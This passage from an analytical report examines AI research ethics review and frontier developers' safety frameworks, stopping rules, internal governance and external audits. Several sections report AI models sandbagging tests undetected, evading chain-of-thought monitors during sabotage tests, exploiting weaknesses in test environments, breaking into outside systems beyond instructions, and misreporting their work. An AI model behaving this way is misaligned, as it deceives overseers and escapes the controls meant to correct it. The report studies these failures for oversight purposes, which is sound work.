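The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, as the rules allowed when authors thought a statement did not apply. As one would expect, the rate was higher among theory papers (25%) than among papers on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Statements contained more words related to "positive" than to "negative", and Ashurst and colleagues suspect that authors had an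 incentive to play down harm. But length and word counts are crude measures of thought, and some authors clearly investigated their work's problems in detail.

The organisers dropped the compulsory statement after one year, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Under the 2026 handbook, authors must still complete a checklist and consider such effects, but they do not need to write a separate section about them.

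Alongside the statements, NeurIPS began to send some papers to ethics reviewers. In 2020 it sent only 13, all with strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The following year, ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers whatever their technical quality. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one on ethical grounds and accepted eight with conditions, all of which their authors met. The two years' outcomes are hard to compare, because the first year's reviewers saw a small, preselected group and the second year's saw almost any paper that raised a concern,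 so the fall in rejections doesn't show that the review became more lenient.

The 2021 conference also produced unusually good evidence on how well flagging works. Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

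The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. When two of them examined the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the organisers found these papers only by searching the submissions for the datasets' names.

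The search is probably the more useful lesson because it took little effort, covered everything, and did not rely on a busy reader's sense of what counts as an ethical problem. Luccioni and colleagues used keyword searches again in 2022, for topics such as facial recognition. In that year's separate track for datasets, 31 of the 81 flagged papers had confirmed ethical issues. The ethics chairs considered the issues in four of these papers severe enough to recommend either rejection or acceptance only after further review.

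NeurIPS (2023) later reported that the share of submissions flagged had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% in a year, and took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. That may be right, but the organisers had also changed the form to make main-track reviewers name a specific concern, which would discourage careless flags even if the papers were no better.

The 2026 NeurIPS ethics review process is advisory. According to the call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers comment on risks and suggest remedies, while only the main programme committee decides which papers to accept. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but it rarely does. The handbook also allows harsher penalties for violations, up to revoking a paper's publication.

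EMNLP, a conference on language processing, published its authors' checklist answers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 of these answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors in the main track answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, 44.9% of the explanations were blank or at most ten words long.

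Ten words can be enough if a paper releases no data. Contradictions are harder to excuse, and 281 of the 1,809 checklists in the main track contained one. Some authors, for example, said they had created no dataset or software but had documented it. Some "yes" answers also lacked substance, because they pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical matters. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew their answers would be public, so publication alone did not make them careful. They recommend blocking blank explanations, having the form disable questions that no longer apply, and asking reviewers to look harder at the answers on risk. The first two changes would make the forms tidier but would not necessarily improve authors' thinking about risk. The third seems more likely to help.

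### Reviews inside companies

*Human participants in AI research* reports that Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013 and that Google DeepMind set up an internal review committee in 2019. Bernstein and colleagues credit the Microsoft programme with considering communities and societies as well as participants, which brings many more projects within its scope. They used it as a model for Stanford's programme.

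Microsoft has a separate process for products, called sensitive-use review. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A central office then examines the case and can impose requirements beyond the company's usual ones. Review depends on how the AI will be used, so the same face-matching software might not need review in a photo album but might need it when a police force wants to buy it. This works well for products with a known customer, but less well for general-purpose models.

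Google's best-known attempt to get outside advice on its AI work was an eight-person external advisory council, announced in late March 2019 to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition. Employees petitioned for the removal of one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The episode shows the risk of choosing members without first winning the staff's trust. The council never reviewed a product, so there is no way to know from this case whether such a council would have improved Google's products.

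People responsible for ethics inside companies are often in a weak position. Bernstein and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that engineers and product managers who work on AI ethics struggle with a lack of accountability and with uncertainty about how much their changes will reduce performance. It may also be unclear who is responsible for ethics. Companies also tend to respond to rules by setting up compliance structures, which do not necessarily change how anyone behaves.

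Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could copy Stanford's method by requiring teams to pass review before they get something they need, such as permission to hire. For a frontier developer, computing time would be an obvious choice, since no team can train a large model without it. The review panel would still need backing when a senior manager objects, which depends on bodies such as a board's safety committee and on protection for staff who dissent.

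### After the approval

Nearly all of these reviews end when the panel or committee gives its opinion. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that this is too early. They write that some researchers have come to see approval as a hurdle to clear, and that a review held in advance cannot deal with every ethical problem in a project. They want committees to review completed research as well.

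Their argument comes from research on people, but it applies at least as well to AI. A panel that never learns what happened to its projects cannot find out which of its warnings were right. Stanford's organisers planned to revisit each project in its annual report to the funder. In the 2026 call, the institute asks grant holders for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the commitments they made to the ethics panel. The institute could check those commitments by asking for one more paragraph in the final report.

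It would also supply badly needed evidence on whether review prevents harm. Stanford has measured what researchers think of its review, and the conferences have counted ethics flags, the words in impact statements and the boxes left blank, but none of this shows whether harm was prevented. An easy first step would be to count how many promised safeguards ended up in the finished system.

### One proposal, two reviews

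Stanford's panel reviewed a project to build a model that predicts how toxic a new chemical would be. While writing their ethics statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to publicise the model's intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel pressed them to go further. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

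An invented case shows how such a review might work from start to finish. A team at a company laboratory proposes to train a model on genetic sequences from public databases so that it can suggest proteins for new vaccines. The data include sequences from viruses that infect humans. The team plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. The project has no human participants and no laboratory work, so neither a human-subject board nor a biosafety committee would normally review it.

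In the first version, the company withholds computing time for the full training run until a panel has reported. The panel includes a virologist, a biosecurity specialist, an engineer from another team and a member from outside the company. They ask what the human virus sequences add to the model. The team trains two small models, one with those sequences and one without, and finds that the one without does almost as well on the vaccine task. The panel recommends leaving the sequences out.

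A user could still download the published model and train it further on the missing viruses, so the panel asks a separate group to try this before release. If the group restores the dangerous abilities, the company will offer the model only through a service it can monitor. The panel gives each condition an owner and a date, and it reviews the project again if the training data changes. The review delays the start of the project by some weeks, and scientists with good reasons to study human viruses get a less useful tool. Another panel might reasonably have kept the data and restricted access from the start.

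In the second version, the team fills in a form a week before release, when the model is already finished. The team truthfully writes that there are no human subjects, that all the data are public and that similar tools already exist. Two colleagues from the same department sign the form, and the company publishes the model as planned.

A project tracker can show "ethics review: complete" whether the panel examined the project closely or only recorded its approval. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the original proposal, the panel's comments and the plan after review, and would have to check whether the team met the panel's conditions. A single file may still mislead, because a careful team can pass a demanding review without changing anything. But if the panel never asked a team to drop a dataset, run another test or delay a release across a hundred projects, it was probably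 just recording approvals.

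## Setting stopping rules and deciding who can invoke them

An ethics panel can attach conditions to a project, but somebody still has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or train further. Developers of the most capable models have tried to settle in advance how they will decide this by publishing frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for testing the models and for what the developer will do if they prove dangerous. The current versions at three leading companies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The companies write and interpret these rules themselves, and can change them.

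### From a threat to a decision

The process starts with a threat, a specific way a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

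Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense if the rule depends on tests, but it excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts some of these dangers on a second list for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

For each threat, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

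Nobody can safely test whether a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon, so developers test proxies, such as whether the model can solve laboratory problems. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It can follow the tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

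Deciding whether the results meet the threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

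The companies differ on what must happen next. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at High. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the model's weights before further development. It requires other safeguards before release and, for some threats, before risky internal use, but never before further training. Anthropic no longer has a fixed requirement to halt at most thresholds. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

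### The safety case

A company needs a safety case to go ahead with a model that has crossed a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind requires one before it releases a model at a critical level. Anthropic has reorganised its recommendations around such arguments because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the Safeguards Report, matches each way that severe harm could happen with the safeguards against it, and describes how well they work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak.

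Suppose a company wants to offer a model that is good at finding software flaws. Its main claim might be that the release will not make major cyberattacks noticeably more likely. It could support this with three further claims, each of which needs its own test: the model refuses to help attackers, monitoring catches anyone who gets round the refusals, and only vetted security firms can use the strongest version.

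OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but if about one attempt in twelve succeeds, a patient attacker can keep trying until one works. The safety case therefore depends heavily on monitoring and restricted access.

A safety case lets critics challenge a particular step in the argument. A good place to start is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. A trick that gets past the refusals might also get past the monitor, just as one weakness disabled both the gateway and the monitor in the earlier risk register example.

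It is harder to say when the argument is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient.

### Fixing the testing effort in advance

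Much can depend on how a company runs its tests. In a hypothetical framework, the company can release a model without extra safeguards only if the upper end of a 95% interval for the model's success rate on 40 hacking tasks is below 50%. The company uses an interval because a different set of 40 tasks might have given a somewhat different score.

One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the share of tasks solved (p), the number of tasks (n) and a constant (z = 1.96 for a 95% interval):

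(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The company tests the model twice, first with basic tools and then with better ones, such as a debugger and a program that keeps track of what the model has already tried.

| Invented test | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18% to 45% | Pass |
| Better tools | 18 of 40 (45%) | 31% to 60% | Fail |

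Both runs use the same model and the same rule. With 40 tasks, a model passes if it solves no more than 13. A company that stopped after the first run could truthfully report that its model had met the standard, even though an attacker with better tools would get much more out of it. The interval doesn't reflect this risk because it accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, not for weak tools.

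The number of attempts matters too. If each try independently had a 30% chance of solving any task, three tries per task would raise the model's expected score from 12 to about 26. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it could easily turn a pass into a fail.

Even the number of tasks can change the result. A model that solves 18 of 40 tasks and one that solves 180 of 400 both have a 45% success rate, but the upper end of the second model's interval is 49.9%, so it just passes. More tasks give better evidence, but a team that keeps adding tasks until the model passes, and then stops, is taking advantage of chance.

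A company should decide on the tasks, tools, number of attempts and computing budget before it sees any results. It should treat this plan as a minimum. If someone finds a better method during testing, the team should use it and count the highest score.

Anthropic's first policy had something like this, setting aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and requiring a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements because specific methods could go out of date. One requirement was to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before that change had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought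 the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Its concern about fixed methods is fair, but setting a minimum that testers can exceed would largely address it.

OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A newer reason to do so is that a model may hold back on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. A score of 12 out of 40 could come from weak tools, a weak model or a model hiding its ability.

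### Who makes the decision

Under all three frameworks, the company itself decides whether to go ahead, though Anthropic also gives a role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | In-house experts, who write the risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts, as needed |
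| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | Receives each decision, and must approve some | Can reverse a decision | Not specified for individual models |
| Can rivals' conduct relax a rule? | Yes, and some promises to delay depend on it | Yes, on published conditions | Yes, as part of judging risk |

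At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive can reject. Under the company's framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can also decide without waiting for it. The company's leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not get another term.

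Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision rather than just an advisory role. But the officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and oversees how the company carries it out. Google DeepMind does not name the people or committee that decide, so outsiders can hardly ask whether they were independent of the team that wanted the release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls the governance section "thin" and notes the continued reliance on internal judgement.

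### When rivals' conduct changes the rule

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

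Google DeepMind considers rivals as part of its ordinary risk assessment. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. It may also judge that its security is adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. It does not attach OpenAI's conditions to either judgement.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon build such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety, and it has not yet matched them. Many people would probably worry most about a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider"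 one.

Anthropic argues that if one company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is reasonable but limited. A company that promised to stop unconditionally might also break that promise under pressure.

But every company can make the same argument. If four developers have equally dangerous models, each can say that its own adds little to the risk from the other three. All four then go ahead, and together they create a danger that none would have accepted alone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps only a little, because the minimum level of protection still depends on the least protective developer.

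Anthropic has some protection against this. It promises to say so when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that risk is a small share of the total. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. But the company still has to judge its rivals' models and safeguards, often from incomplete information, and outsiders will find that judgement very hard to check.

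### Builders, risk staff, auditors and the board

Companies in many industries divide risk control among three groups. The people who run an activity manage its risks, specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. The board oversees all three. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes this arrangement as the Three Lines Model, and Prickett (2026), in *IIA publishes guidance on how the Three Lines Model and ERM can…*, reports that the institute has issued new guidance on using it.

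In a frontier laboratory, each would need roughly the following access and powers:

| | Must be able to see | Must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Team that builds the model | Live logs, test results and known faults | Any run it is responsible for, at once |
| Risk staff | The same records, without having to ask the builders, and plans for the next run | Training, internal use or release, unless a named executive overrules them in writing |
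| Internal audit | All records, including those of the risk staff and the chief executive | No model directly, but it can take any finding straight to the board |
| Board committee | Audit reports, serious incidents and every objection that an executive overruled | Training, internal use and release, and any restart |

Internal auditors should not approve or block releases, because they would later have to audit their own decisions. Their independence comes from reporting to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check.

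A board committee that meets every few months cannot act in time to stop an agent that is breaking out of its test environment, so an engineer on duty needs the power to stop it without asking permission. There is usually time to think before a restart. A sensible rule would let almost anyone close to the work stop it, but require someone more senior and less involved to approve restarting it.

The companies' frameworks cover some of this. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports. Anthropic's board receives each risk report, along with staff criticism of it. The companies that signed the 2026 White House accord also each promised a board committee to evaluate audit reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

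Internal audit is the weakest part. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both advises on releases and oversees whether the company follows its framework. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Google DeepMind assesses its own adherence at least once a year. None of the three frameworks assigns this job to internal auditors who report to the board. Fixing this would be fairly cheap, since large companies already have such auditors for their accounts.

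### Models used only inside the lab

A stopping rule that applies only at release does not cover internal use, though a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily halted the internal rollout of an experimental model designed to work on its own for long periods, according to GMX's *OpenAI pauses new AI model after it kept 'escaping'*. Researchers had found the model identifying weaknesses in its closed test environment and trying to exploit them to finish its tasks.

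All three frameworks cover internal use to some degree. OpenAI includes agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind requires approval for "high-risk internal deployments" of models that reach its levels for misalignment or automated research.

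Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Staff may already be using the model when the company makes that determination, so the analysis could come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. It reports using a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning staff could not use the model until it passed. This is the right time for a check if the danger is a model misbehaving inside the lab. A framework could make this check a standing rule and also require a register of every internal model, showing who uses it, what it can access and how much computing power it uses. Without a register, risk staff and auditors depend on the builders to tell them a model exists.

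Monitoring the model is also getting harder. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. The company found that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage. It behaved better than its predecessor overall, so these results raise more concern about the monitors than about Astra. A laboratory still needs records of what a model did, from systems that the model cannot alter.

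### What OpenAI halted in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best test so far of whether a leading developer will halt work over safety concerns. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. This was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

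On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet new security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient.

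OpenAI delayed Astra but did not halt all development. That may well have been consistent with its framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its warning. But a company can satisfy such a rule by writing its own standard, which makes the rule a condition on further work rather than a firm stop. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still applied the 2025 threshold to Astra.

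The clearest case is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports two reasons from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done for users, and it was more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks on its own, which makes both faults more dangerous.

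Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization.

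This is good evidence that researchers inside a company can raise concerns and get a valuable product stopped shortly before launch, but weaker evidence that the written thresholds work. Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not a new level of dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's framework, such behaviour can count against a model when the company judges its safeguards, but the framework sets no threshold for dishonesty. Jain and her colleagues had to decide for themselves how much was too much, and other managers might have decided differently with the same test results.

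The episode also shows that companies can judge the same danger differently. In August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Either company could have been right about its own models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry needed tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Companies that could rely on such tools would have less reason to relax their rules because of rivals.

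### Commitments that companies have loosened

Because the companies can rewrite their frameworks, a promise to stop may disappear before anyone has to keep it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. These are some of the ways in which it and OpenAI have loosened their rules, with the reasons they gave:

| Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full testing every six months, not every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests and better methods |
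| Anthropic, March 2025: no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | It needs solutions across society and does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic, May 2025: the main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model |
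| Anthropic, February 2026: no more promise to pause whatever rivals do | One company's pause could leave less careful developers in the lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026: full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | The company is growing, and some of the information is highly sensitive |

The most important change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter measures are now only recommendations. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen".

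Two weeks before changing its policy, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing does not prove that the company changed the policy to avoid a pause, and crossing that particular threshold would have required it to write a safety argument, not to stop automatically. But a rule made in advance is valuable because the company cannot change it when it becomes hard to follow, and rewriting it so close to a threshold gives up much of that value.

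Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. It relaxed both rules in the same update. The delay was trivial, and the company deserves credit for disclosing these lapses itself. Still, a reader of the log cannot easily tell whether the company changed a rule because it was badly written or because it was inconvenient.

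OpenAI's decision on persuasion also drew criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still track the risk. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. That seems the better choice, because a tentative threshold at least requires someone to keep testing.

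Revisions have also made frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In the same month Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier of thresholds, so that some safeguards apply earlier. Companies need to correct rules that turn out to be wrong, and an unrevised framework from 2023 would be of little use now. A waiting period could allow such corrections without making stopping rules too easy to escape. A company could tighten a rule at once, but a looser rule would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun.

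### Channels for staff

An engineer or safety researcher will often know that a company has broken its own rules long before a director or an outsider does. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, there must also be a way to send it to a board member. The company promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published an expanded reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

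At OpenAI, any employee can raise a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. Google DeepMind's framework mentions escalation procedures but does not describe how an employee would use them.

People can only report problems they know about, so access to information matters as much as the reporting channel. Anthropic's policy relies on employees who have read the full risk report to object if the public version leaves out something important. Two hundred readers should be enough if they include people who understand the tests and have no stake in the release.

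These channels mainly carry concerns up through the company, but some staff also have to talk to people outside it. A company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, especially about models that can carry out cyberattacks, but researchers who work with an outside evaluator may reasonably believe they are allowed to share it. A researcher who is unsure of the limits may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

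Companies could reduce that uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator and naming someone who can answer questions about unclear cases within a day. The board's safety committee could also review any proposed dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect, with access to the evidence and the employee's account. Whistleblowers would still need legal protection, but this review would make it harder for managers to remove a critic without independent scrutiny of their reasons.

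## Using outside auditors

Most of the people who can invoke a stopping rule, or report that a company has broken one, work for the company or sit on its board. In an external audit, an outside body checks the company against stated criteria and gives a written opinion. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies that signed the 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. These auditors could do several quite different jobs.

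### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Outsiders could check the invented hacking rule from the previous section, with its 40 tasks and 50% limit, in three ways, and a good result on one doesn't settle the others. A model tester would run the 40 tasks and count how many the model solves. A compliance auditor would check whether the company itself ran the tests before release, with the tools it had promised, and sent the results to the people making the decision. Someone judging whether the rule is adequate would ask why the limit is 50%, and whether success on 40 set tasks is good evidence about real attacks.

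Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, define auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour and performance are consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. The entity can be a person, part of an organisation or a technical system. They add that the main goal is to show adherence to an existing baseline. Judging adequacy hardly counts as auditing by that standard, because the baseline itself is in dispute.

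Much of the work outsiders now do on frontier AI is of this disputed kind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants outside investigators to spend more time producing evidence, as scientists do, and less time checking claims.

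### The steps of an audit

Compliance is the easiest of the three to turn into a procedure. This is how an audit of one invented release rule might go:

| Step | What the auditor and company settle or do |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The safety group must receive all test results two working days before a release decision |
| Scope | Every model that the company released or opened to its staff in 2026 |
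| Access | Direct access to the test system and decision log, and private interviews with staff |
| Sampling | 59 decisions at random, plus every decision in which an executive overruled the safety group |
| Findings | In three cases the results arrived after the decision |
| Opinion | The company followed the rule, with three exceptions |
| Publication | The opinion and findings in full, except for details that would help an attacker |
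| Follow-up | The company blocks decisions that have no results attached, and the auditor tests the block six months later |

Audit criteria need to be specific enough for two auditors to reach the same answer from the same records. A requirement for "adequate safeguards" would be too vague. It also matters a great deal whether auditors can search the company's systems or only read documents that managers have picked for them.

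Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion if they haven't seen enough evidence. AI auditors should have the same option, since a company that withholds records could otherwise get a mildly worded approval. Before the work starts, the auditor and the company should agree on what the company may remove from the published report, because by the end the company knows which findings are embarrassing.

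### When firms decide whether an audit applies

Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, is an example of auditing in which the firm controls the scope. An independent auditor calculates how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

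The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. Roughly, the tool's output has to be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters also look at CVs and interviews can therefore decide that its tool falls outside the law, without having to tell anyone.

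Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look for audits by 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to job applicants that the law requires. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with no report might have no hiring tool to audit, might have judged its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law.

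The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of how the city enforced the law found something similar. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

A frontier developer that decides which models its framework covers has much the same freedom as those employers. An auditor should start from a complete register of the company's models and ask the company to explain in writing why it left any of them out of the framework.

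### How many decisions to check

Suppose a company made several hundred decisions last year about releasing, updating or internally using its models, and skipped a required step in 5% of them. If an auditor checks n of these decisions at random, the chance of missing every failure is about 0.95 to the power n. That chance is about 36% for a sample of 20 and about 5% for a sample of 59.

An auditor who samples 59 decisions and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the company skips a required step less than 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to sample about 299 decisions.

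This assumes that the auditor recognises every skipped step. If staff completed the missing paperwork afterwards, the auditor may spot only half of the failures, and the numbers get much worse:

| Decisions sampled | Chance of missing every failure if the auditor spots all those in the sample | Chance if the auditor spots half |
|---|---|---|
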